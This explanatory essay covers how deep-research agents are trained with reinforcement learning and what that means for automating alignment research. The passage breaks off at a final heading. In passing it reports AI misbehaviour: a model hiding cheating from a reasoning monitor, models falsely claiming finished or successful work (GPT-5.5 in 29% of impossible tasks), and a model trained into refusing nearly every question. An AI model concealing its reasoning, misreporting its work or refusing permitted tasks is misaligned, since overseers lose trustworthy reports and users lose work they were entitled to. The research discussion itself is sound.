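# What the training of deep-research agents implies for automating alignment research

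## What are research agents trained on, and what does alignment research ask of them?

A deep-research agent is a language model that takes a question, searches and reads over many steps, and then writes a cited answer or report. It sends queries to a search engine, opens some of the results, and searches again based on what it has read. Since 2024, companies and universities have used reinforcement learning, a form of training by scored trial and error, to make models better at this.

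Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A leading proposal for keeping very capable systems safe is to let AI agents do a growing share of this work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, examines that plan. Deep-research agents already read papers and write about them, which resembles one part of what alignment researchers do. Whether their work resembles alignment research in other ways depends largely on what their training rewards.

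### Reinforcement learning in outline

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and therefore to each possible output. In training, researchers call a model viewed this way the policy. The policy produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. An agent's output includes its searches as well as its final text.

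Let x be a question, y an output, θ the model's weights and r(x, y) the reward. Training algorithms differ in how they adjust θ, but all are designed to maximize the average of r(x, y) when y is sampled from the policy π_θ(y | x). The reward source is whatever supplies r. Usually r is a proxy reward, an easily obtained score that stands in for the quality the developer cares about but cannot measure thousands of times a day.

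Recent work on training research agents has mostly involved finding new things to score. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Mathematics and programming suited this training well because a program can check the result. Google added Deep Research to its Gemini assistant that December, and OpenAI released a product of the same name in February 2025. Academic groups soon published open recipes for training such agents. The simplest use retrieval-verified training, in which the questions have short answers found in documents and a program compares the agent's answer with the right one.

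A ten-page report has no single right answer to match, so developers turned to language-model judges, which score another model's output. A judge often marks the report against each item in a list of written criteria, and the resulting score is called a rubric reward.

By the start of 2026, alignment teams were using more general agents. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay about his work at Anthropic, Jan Leike (2026) reports that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard evaluations mostly on its own, and doing most of the transcript reading. The transcripts record what other models said and did.

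### How people check alignment research

Alignment researchers spend many of their hours on code, evaluations and transcripts, but these do not settle whether a piece of work is good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it. In the first, they check whether a measured quantity improves. Some alignment work fits here, such as trying to reduce the rate at which a model games its tests. In the second, which he calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics and formal proof in this group because humans have a decent record of agreeing on whether a proof is correct. In the third, conceptual research, people have to evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about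 it, because neither experiment nor proof is available when they need to judge it.

Most published alignment work that involves experiments on models is normal science, usually called empirical alignment research. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues penalised a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that the penalty hid the cheating without stopping it. Conceptual alignment research includes early arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, analyses of how a trained system could develop its own goals, and overall safety strategies.

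Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, and has little to do with how clever or abstract it is. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because predictions and mathematics could test it. Conceptual work can also become empirical. The 2018 proposal to supervise AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge began as an argument, and researchers later ran it as an experiment. Formal work can be partly conceptual. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include attempts to formalise agency, or reasoning under logical uncertainty. Researchers can prove the theorem in such a paper, but they can judge only by argument whether the definition captures the notion people had in mind.

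Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research. Philosophers, futurists and political thinkers disagree persistently, while physicists mostly do not, and he takes this as a sign that human judgment is less reliable in those fields. He adds that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, which gives a trainer some signal to use. People in the field also disagree about how much conceptual work alignment needs, with some thinking it is nearly all that matters and others thinking it is almost irrelevant.

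### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Individual tasks vary as much as whole fields do. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in a 2024 essay, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt the distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and one project usually contains both kinds.

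An experiment from OpenAI shows how. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk, describes how he and his colleagues let a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for humans who supervise a system more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label fresh data, and then trained the large model on those imperfect labels. The usual score for such experiments is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and the best achievable result that a method closes:

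(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the score the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the method recovers three quarters of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The large models outperformed their small supervisors on a range of standard language tasks, but only barely at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

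The argument is clear up to this point, but its implications for human supervision are less clear. Leike himself said that humans differ from small models and that the inference to human supervision is reasoning by analogy, not a proof.

Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to list what makes it one, and readers can say which of two paragraphs is better written. Human feedback works as a reward for these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise task" only for a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon it.

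Systematic reviewer errors do more harm in training than random ones, which tend to cancel over many thousands of scores. When reviewers share a blind spot, every update pushes the policy the same way, and the errors that survive are the ones people are least likely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two such tasks as central to alignment research. One is judging how much an indirect measurement shows. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberately planted faults, and must decide how much the results reveal about the system itself. The other is adding up evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a model is safe, starting from even. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend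 on one untested assumption, and the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1. (The ten-paper case comes from Bowkis and colleagues; the figures are added here as an illustration.) The conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even though every paper might be correct as far as it goes.

Physics recovered from its mistaken belief in the aether because other people kept running experiments. Alignment research may have fewer chances to correct its mistakes this way. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, also of the AI Security Institute, suggests that the field may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something and see how it turns out, and that this may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

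Researchers disagree about how much of a researcher's day this affects. *Alignment is not solved* puts decisions of taste at a very small fraction of the team's time, and points to areas where progress already has a usable measure. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even crisp work involves judgments that are easy to overlook. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation, interpret what happened and decide what to report. It might also give a file a name that reveals to the other model that it is being tested, a slip that few human researchers would make or think to check for. Hours seem the wrong measure here, because choosing what to test can take an afternoon but determine what a month of experiments is able to show. Leike grants that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite a good deal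 of effort, and that the reason is unclear.

Writing reports and choosing experiments both take research judgment, which here means skill at choosing questions, weighing conflicting evidence and predicting which approach will work.

### Two senses of transfer

People who say that the training of research agents will "transfer" to alignment may mean that the agent's skills carry over, so a model that learned to search, compare sources and notice contradictions on ordinary questions does the same on alignment questions. Or they may mean that developers can reuse the training method by running the same kind of reinforcement learning on alignment questions, which requires a source of reward for those questions.

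Carlsmith expects some of both. Training on crisp metrics might produce general abilities that carry over to areas where nobody can score the work well, though he worries that this route needs more powerful, and therefore more dangerous, systems. Companies that want to automate biology or medicine have to learn how to evaluate difficult research, and their techniques might also help with alignment.

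Evidence for one sense is weak evidence for the other. An agent could be very good at finding alignment papers while nobody knows how to score an alignment argument. A team could also devise a good score for alignment proposals and find that years of training on trivia had given its agent no initial advantage.

The first sense also creates a measurement problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at the seemingly similar task of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The training can be no better than the honesty tests it relies on, and someone must be able to recognise a good experiment to find out whether the skill carried over. Whether training on easier questions tends to carry over at all is a separate, unresolved dispute.

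### The reward sources, and a question to try them on

Seven reward sources are in use or have serious proponents.

| Reward source | What supplies the score |
|---|---|
| Findable answers | A program compares the agent's short answer with the one in a document |
| Cited sources | A checker, usually a language model, compares each cited document with the sentence that cites it |
| Language-model judges | A language model grades the whole output, often against a rubric |
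| Citation counts | The number of later papers that cite a piece of work, or a forecast of that number |
| Resolved predictions | The eventual outcome, set against the probability that the agent gave beforehand |
| Experiments | The measured result of running what the agent proposed or built |
| Expert feedback | A researcher's rating, ranking or correction |

A specific question makes it easier to see what these can do. One invented example is "Does training a model to admit uncertainty on short factual questions make it admit uncertainty in long tasks?"

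Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that current systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, as reporting that the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples when given impossible programming tasks. Suppose an agent answers the invented question with a report that reviews earlier studies, argues for an expected result and designs a test.

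A reward for findable answers could score whether the agent correctly retrieved what an earlier study measured on short questions, but not the main conclusion, that a habit learned on one-line answers survives a day of programming, because no document contains it. Checking the cited sources could establish source support, meaning that each cited document says what the sentence citing it claims, but not argument soundness, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. A language-model judge with a rubric could mark whether the report separates short tasks from long ones and proposes a control group, though it might well pass a plausible mistake that it would have made itself.

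Citation counts could show, some years later, whether other researchers used the report, but not whether they were right to. If somebody ran the proposed test, the agent could be scored on the probability it had given to the outcome, but a lucky guess from bad reasoning would score as well as a good forecast. An agent that ran the test itself could be rewarded for a measured change in, for example, how often the newly trained model admits that a task is unfinished. That measurement would not show whether the change would hold for other tasks, or whether the model had only learned to sound unsure.

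Experts could score what the other sources miss, including whether the test was worth running. But they could not correct an error they all share, and their time is scarce. Leike bets that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. If he is right, training on expert feedback could make an agent somewhat better than training on the same experts' examples could.

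## How does reinforcement learning train a deep-research agent?

Published recipes for training open research agents mostly use two of these reward sources, findable answers and language-model judges with rubrics. The learning algorithm is nearly the same for both.

### One training step

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) treats a research agent as a language model with four kinds of action: writing out its reasoning, calling a tool, writing its answer, and attaching a citation to a claim. The paper's own agent, also named DR Tulu, has tools for searching the web, reading pages, and searching paragraphs of scientific papers. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The attempt ends when the model writes a final answer.

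During training, the model makes several attempts at each question. The attempts differ because the model samples its text at random, and a small difference in the first search can lead to different documents and a different report. Each step of DR Tulu's training covered 32 questions, with eight attempts at each. Once all 256 attempts have scores, the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each one with the other attempts at the same question. The result is the group-relative advantage:

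(reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The group mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.2, so the first attempt has an advantage of +1.5 and the other three have −0.5 each. GRPO then makes the text of the first attempt more probable and the text of the others less probable. It discourages large changes in a single update, and it does not train the model on the text that the search tools returned, since the model did not write it.

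Only score differences within a group affect training. If all four attempts score 0.8, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. If they score 0.44, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, the advantages are the same as in the example, although the attempts are almost equally good. This is convenient for alignment questions, because the method needs only scores that rank the attempts sensibly, not a known answer. But a judge's slight and possibly mistaken preference can change the model as much as a large, well-founded one.

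Everything the model wrote in one attempt receives the same advantage. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reinforces useless searches when the final report is good, and discourages the searches that found the right documents when the report is badly written.

### Matching a known answer

Search-R1, which Bowen Jin and colleagues published in 2025, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to search, mainly on questions with short answers. WebExplorer and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch used similar methods. An example of this format is a question from SimpleQA, a public test of factual knowledge, that asks for the names of the two scientists who first isolated the bacterium *Azotobacter salinestris* from saline soils.

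In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. If one attempt in four is right, its advantage is again +1.5, and each wrong attempt gets −0.5. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the question has no effect. A question is therefore useful only while the model gets it right sometimes but not always, so developers need harder questions as the model improves.

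Many of the questions come from existing collections such as HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Developers also have language models write new ones. For an early stage of DR Tulu's training, Shao and colleagues took questions from several collections and added 916 that imitate BrowseComp, a difficult test for browsing agents. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied worked examples for the model to copy, averaging 2.4 tool calls on the HotpotQA questions and 8.6 on the BrowseComp-style ones. As the Search-R1 group and others had done, the team discarded examples whose final answer did not match the stored answer. Two answers matched if their wording overlapped almost completely or if a language model considered them equivalent. Because this kind of filter checks only the final answer, it keeps lucky guesses along with answers found by careful search.

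Agents from this line of work do poorly when asked for full reports. Shao and colleagues tested them on four benchmarks, which cover syntheses of scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2), medical conversations (HealthBench), scholarly questions from many fields (ResearchQA), and general research reports (DeepResearchBench). Search-R1, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 14.9 points out of 100, and Tongyi DeepResearch, with 30 billion, averaged 50.0. Qwen3-8B, a general open model from Alibaba, scored 36.5 when given ten search results to answer from.

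These figures do not isolate the effect of the training, because Search-R1 is built on an older model than Qwen3-8B and the short-answer agents lost marks on ScholarQA-CS2 for not producing citations. An ablation, in which researchers remove one ingredient and train again, gives better evidence. When Shao and colleagues removed the long reports from their worked examples and left only the short-answer questions, scores on all the report benchmarks fell substantially. Removing the short-answer questions instead left those scores largely unchanged. Later reinforcement learning on long reports alone raised average accuracy on three short-answer tests from 58.0% to 61.3%, so skills did carry over from long reports to short answers.

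### Marking a report against a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria for each question, using a reference answer from a strong model. The reward is the weighted average of a judge's marks on these criteria, which stay fixed throughout training.

DR Tulu's reward has the same basic form. For a question x and a report y, each rubric item k has a criterion rₖ and a weight wₖ, and the score is

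S(x, y) = [Σₖ wₖ · Judge(rₖ, y)] ÷ [Σ wₖ over the items with wₖ > 0]

The judge gives 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it does not. An item with a negative weight describes a fault. The sum in the denominator excludes these items, so a report that meets every other criterion and has no faults scores 1, and any fault lowers the score.

For example, the rubric for the invented question about admitting uncertainty might include items for correctly stating what an earlier study measured on short questions (weight 2), separating short tasks from long ones (weight 1) and proposing a control group (weight 1), plus a fault item for copying long passages from sources (weight −1). If a report receives marks of 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 on these items, its score is (2 + 0.5 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.375. Mentioning a control group in passing might earn half a mark on the third item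 and raise the score to 0.5, even if the control made no sense.

### How DR Tulu's criteria change during training

A fixed rubric has several weaknesses as a training target. A model that writes one from memory may not know what a good answer contains, so it tends to write vague items, such as "the response should discuss benchmarks", which a report can satisfy even if its claims are false. Shao and colleagues found that only 22% of criteria stated a specific fact when the model wrote them without search, compared with 56% when it had search results.

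Fixed criteria also miss faults that nobody expected. In a small demonstration, the team trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey of a technique that combines language models with search. The only initial criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the technique. Some attempts turned into Python code, which that criterion did not discourage. In a parallel run where the rubric could change, new items penalised the code and it became less common.

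The advantage formula also causes a problem once every attempt satisfies a criterion, because the criterion then raises all the scores equally and no longer favours any attempt.

DR Tulu's method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, works as follows.

1. Before training, software searches the web or a collection of papers for each question. A language model receives the results and writes an initial set of criteria, which stays in use throughout.
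2. At each training step, the policy makes its eight attempts. A second model, the rubric generator, receives the question, all eight attempts, the material they found and the existing criteria.
3. The generator writes up to five new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse. Positive ones describe strengths or useful facts that the rubric did not yet cover. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look accurate.
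4. The judge marks every attempt on the initial and the added criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The software deletes any added criterion on which all the attempts received the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps the five whose marks vary most.

This gives the grader information that no single attempt had. If one of the eight attempts finds an important paper, the generator can turn it into a criterion that the other seven fail. But a fact that neither the initial search nor any attempt found is unlikely to enter the rubric. Keeping the criteria with the most varied marks also favors those on which the attempts differ, which are not necessarily the most important. If all eight attempts share a crucial flaw, the generator has no contrast between them from which to write a criterion.

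DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, most of them from GPT-5. It then trained with evolving rubrics on about 9,000 questions, including real user queries and questions from the *Rubrics as Rewards* data. In addition to the rubric reward, it received smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching and citation quality. The main run took 4,000 steps, 70 days and roughly 27,000 GPU hours.

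With the team's search tools but no further training, Qwen3-8B averaged 31.9 on the four report benchmarks. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. Imitation accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

The ablations suggest that starting with good criteria mattered more than evolving them. One comparison started from an earlier version of the model, which averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with question-specific criteria from a model without search, and 56.7 with criteria written from search results. In a longer comparison, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average by at most two points, though the gap widened as training went on. Training on random rewards did worse than training with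 or without the evolving criteria. Removing the citation reward partway through made little difference to the average (61.2 without it, 60.6 with it), but the team switched it back on near the end of the main run because citation performance had dropped.

### Building the evidence before the question

DR Tulu starts with a question and then works out how to grade the answer. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEEPRUBRIC* that a question alone reveals too little about what a good report should contain, so they collect evidence first and derive both the question and the rubric from it.

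The process begins with a topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, retrieves documents on the topic and proposes up to six sub-questions. It keeps a sub-question only if the retrieved documents support an answer, then divides it again, to a depth of three levels. The resulting evidence tree averages about 55 nodes, of which 39 are leaves, the most specific sub-questions.

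The same model then selects about five leaves and merges them, step by step, into one broad research question. It also uses those leaves to write a rubric of about seven criteria. Some 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting passages. The others are logical criteria, which require a comparison, an inference or a synthesis and have no document attached. Finally, GPT-5.1 audits each question and its rubric. It revised 91.5% of the 9,838 pairs and rejected 7.9%, which left 9,064 for training.

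The method is designed to produce questions that the collected documents can largely answer. For the invented question about uncertainty, a tree might lead to studies of how models express doubt on short questions, and to a request to compare them. It would not produce a factual criterion for what happens in long tasks, because no document reports that. A logical criterion could require the report to discuss long tasks, but the judge would have no evidence to check the conclusion against. This limits how far the method can be reused for alignment research, at least for the questions researchers most want to settle.

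DeepRubric-8B also started from Qwen3-8B and needed only 200 worked examples before reinforcement learning. A judge scored each rubric criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric score made up half of the reward, and formatting, citations and searching made up the rest. On the three DR Tulu benchmarks other than HealthBench, the average score rose from 60.8 after imitating the worked examples to 68.3 after 140 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about 750 GPU-hours.

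Zhu and colleagues describe this as matching DR Tulu with roughly 13 times fewer GPU-hours, but they compare it with DR Tulu after 1,900 steps, when it averaged 68.2. Shao and colleagues report a final average of 69.8 on the same three benchmarks after 4,000 steps, though the two teams tested on somewhat different sets of questions. DeepRubric reached 69.4 when its developers doubled the number of training questions and steps. It also ran on different chips and searched local copies of its documents during training, which is faster than searching the live web. The number of attempts is therefore a fairer measure of efficiency than GPU time, and DeepRubric needed 6.8 times fewer attempts than the 1,900-step DR Tulu.

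To test the evidence tree, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the criteria. After 75 steps, the full method averaged 67.1, tree-based criteria without GPT-5.1's revisions 65.6, criteria written from the question alone 64.8, and criteria written from a search on the question 63.3. The tree-based criteria had an advantage because the questions had been composed from the same trees. Criteria written from a search did worse than those written from the question alone, whereas in DR Tulu's experiment they did better by about a point. Both differences are too small to show whether a single search helps.

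In a more direct test, which involved no training, the team changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names, dates, or whether a finding had been replicated. Judges using tree-based criteria preferred the original in 93.9% of cases, compared with 86.8% for judges using criteria from a search. This is good evidence that the criteria catch factual errors. The altered reports contained no faulty inferences, so the test doesn't show whether the criteria would catch those.

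### Giving credit to individual searches

Even with better rubrics, all the steps in an attempt share one advantage. *Dr.Credit* describes a way to reward steps separately. Each time the agent opens a page, a judge compares the contents with the rubric and with the evidence already collected for each item. The step gets credit only for new support, so finding the same fact again adds nothing. A search gets credit when a page from its results later proves useful. GRPO then adds this step-level credit to the advantage of the whole attempt.

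Trained on DeepRubric's questions, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks with step-level credit and 58.2 with ordinary GRPO. One of the four consisted of held-out DeepRubric questions, but step-level credit also raised scores on the other three. On the same benchmarks and with identical tools, the two earlier agents, DR Tulu and DeepRubric, averaged 55.5 and 55.2, so neither way of writing criteria has a clear lead.

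The credit still depends on the rubric. In research, the most valuable thing a search can reveal is often an unexpected problem with the question's premise, but the search would get no extra credit for this unless a criterion happened to cover it.

### Which judges measured the gains

Language-model judges measured almost all of these gains, and some of those judges had also supplied the training signal. In DR Tulu's training, GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-4.1 generated the evolving criteria. DeepRubric's training judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which graded none of its benchmarks. The table gives each agent's score before and after reinforcement learning.

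| Benchmark | Model that graded it | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3 → 88.3 | 79.5 → 86.0 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 38.1 → 52.8 | not tested |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.5 → 75.7 | 64.8 → 75.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | Gemini 2.5 models | 39.0 → 45.4 | 38.0 → 43.6 |

DR Tulu improved on ResearchQA, where its training judge did the grading, and on HealthBench, where the grader was the model that had written many of its training criteria. Its largest gain was on ScholarQA-CS2, which Gemini graded, and much of that gain was in citations. This suggests that the agent had not mainly learned to score well with the two models used in training, because its scores should then have stayed flat under Gemini.

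In another experiment with a similar result, Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu had started, and trained for 1,000 steps. The four-benchmark average reached 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models at the same stage and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The replacement lowered the score by one point on ResearchQA and by 2.5 points on HealthBench, the largest drop. So a familiar grader may have helped DR Tulu a little, but it explains at most a small part of the gain. The experiment can't rule out a preference that all these judges share, which would raise scores under every one of them.

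The only check outside that circle is a small human evaluation. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three evaluators with research experience compared 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written them. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric's report in 12 cases and DR Tulu's in 8, with 10 ties. DeepRubric's lead was clearer on factual support, at 15 to 7 with 8 ties. The evaluators did not compare either agent with its earlier version, so their votes do not show how much reinforcement learning had improved the reports.

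The training reward alone would have been a misleading measure of the model's performance. When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and began reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, the model earned a higher training reward than the one first trained to imitate worked examples, but did far worse on the benchmarks. They suspect that when every attempt at a question is poor, the attempts don't really differ in quality, so the judge chooses between them based on superficial features.

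## Does training on questions with findable answers teach research judgment?

Training on questions with findable answers favours habits that researchers need. These include writing good queries, continuing to search when the first results are useless, and combining facts from several pages. They also include some cross-checking, since an agent that compares two pages will sometimes catch a mistake in one of them.

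Research also requires choosing the question, deciding between conflicting findings, and recognising when the evidence settles nothing. Retrieval-verified training scores none of these skills. The developer supplies the question, and the stored answer presupposes that the documents agree or that somebody has already decided between them. An agent that says the evidence is insufficient earns 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

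### What the filter removes

Before training starts, developers remove most of the cases that need judgment, because automatic scoring needs a stored answer. Question writers therefore begin with facts that some document states.

Suppose three studies bear on the invented question about admitting uncertainty. Two found that the habit carried over from short questions to long tasks, and the third, which used a different model, found that it did not. A question writer could ask which model the third study used or what rate it measured. But the question of whether the three studies together show that the habit carries over is excluded, because it has no stored answer. Any question whose best answer is that the studies are too different to compare is excluded for the same reason. The more experts disagree about a question, the less likely it is to be included.

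*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added conflicting evidence to 1,114 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. It put paraphrased copies of one false claim, called echoes, into the collection that the agents searched, and left the passage with the right answer in place. It then measured how often agents switched to the false answer on questions they had answered correctly before the change. Search-R1, the early search agent trained on short answers, switched on 48% of these questions with one echo and 66% with eight. Qwen2.5-7B, the model Search-R1 was trained from, switched on 61% with eight.

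The agents did fairly well when they saw both sides of the conflict. Yang and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B and two agents they had trained from it. With eight echoes, the models adopted the false claim in 25–34% of cases when they had retrieved the right passage, compared with 70–85% when they had not. The agent trained on exact matches had learned to search better, finding the passage more often than the untrained model (31% against 20%). But when it missed the passage, it accepted the false claim more often (82% against 70%). These comparisons are approximate because each model's figures cover only the questions it had originally answered correctly.

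The echoes also ended searches early. Search-R1 went from about 2.5 searches per question to 1.9, since nothing in its training gave it a reason to keep searching after finding a page that stated an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in deep-research agents facing a single misleading document. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites an earlier finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. These conflicts are mild by research standards. The echoes offered no support for the false claim, whereas two alignment papers that disagree will usually both have experimental support.

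### Questions with no answer

The usual reward also discourages agents from admitting that they don't know. Suppose that an agent's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing then earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs λ, guessing earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is better than abstaining only when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

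With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with λ = 3, only above 75%.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect by deleting the passages that answered their test questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of training with the usual reward, the rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. But the untrained model also showed little judgment. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so most of the 47% reflected a general readiness to decline.

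*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested one remedy, adding unanswerable questions to the training data, and found its effects erratic. The model was again Qwen2.5-7B. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 52% of the test questions and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. When it had first learned to imitate worked examples, the same mixture raised refusals to only 2%. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing and no worked examples, the model soon refused 99.9% of questions, because a refusal took no searching and always earned the reward.

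Both teams found rewards that work better. Zhang and colleagues give a larger reward for refusing questions that the model usually gets wrong. With the best setting, the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. Yang and colleagues penalise wrong answers and train on collections in which they have inserted echoes or have rewritten or deleted the key passage. Their agents switched to the false answer on 29–31% of questions with eight echoes.

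Yang and colleagues also had to change GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels λ when every attempt at a question is either an abstention (reward 0) or a wrong answer (reward −λ). With two abstentions and six wrong answers, the advantages are about +1.7 and −0.6 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. In their runs with λ = 0.1, standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. They instead subtracted the group's mean without dividing, which preserved the size of the penalty.

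The training method can teach an agent to decline, provided that the trainer knows when declining is right. Yang and colleagues knew because they had deleted the evidence and checked that the search engine couldn't find it elsewhere. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a test set whose 25 no-answer questions are altered versions of solvable ones. Zhang and colleagues decide by the model's own success rate, which measures the model's limits but not whether the evidence is sufficient. Experts may disagree about whether the published evidence settles an open alignment question, so a trainer would need research judgment to label the example.

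### The argument from breadth

These experiments used small models trained mostly on Wikipedia questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much broader training to generalise, including to work that nobody can check automatically. He argued this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei's argument starts from the history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and handled other kinds of text poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He thinks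 the added tasks are meant to make the model generalise, so they don't need to cover every skill.

Patel objected that if models generalised, it would matter less whether a task was verifiable. Amodei answered that they already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", though he gave no measurements in that exchange. He was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one bit of fundamental uncertainty, as he described it, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If he is wrong, he expects systems that can do all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

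The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei, but notes that models do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than people tend to think, if you count the parts of larger tasks. This supports Amodei's case because some parts of research judgment, such as predicting an experiment's result, can eventually be checked.

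Bowkis and colleagues cite the interview and doubt that this kind of generalisation will extend to alignment research tasks that are hard to supervise. They accept that models write well. But developers can train on reliable human ratings of writing and similar tasks, which explains the skill better than generalisation from mathematics or code. Amodei's account of reinforcement learning includes subjective ratings as well as checkable answers, so a company's finished model gives little evidence about which of the two produced a given skill.

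Their broader argument distinguishes the true task, which developers want an agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. Relying on the proxy requires three things:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This relationship survives the move from training to real use.
3. The agent's performance itself survives that move.

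Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training an agent on data from its real use. That seems too optimistic for research judgment, since continued training also needs a way to score the agent's work. If nobody can grade the agent's judgments, more of this data won't correct them.

In retrieval-verified training, the proxy is finding stored answers, while a true task might be deciding what several alignment papers jointly show. The two tasks overlap a good deal, and an agent that misses the relevant papers will do badly at both. But the echo experiments show how performance on them can diverge, since the agent that searched better was apparently also easier to fool when its search failed. Yang and colleagues could detect this because they knew the right answers, but a developer who couldn't grade the true task would have seen only the training score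 rise.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which proxies will work, or they could get better at grading the true task. With better grading, they could in principle train on the true task directly, though using a proxy might still take fewer resources.

### Agents with a whole research question

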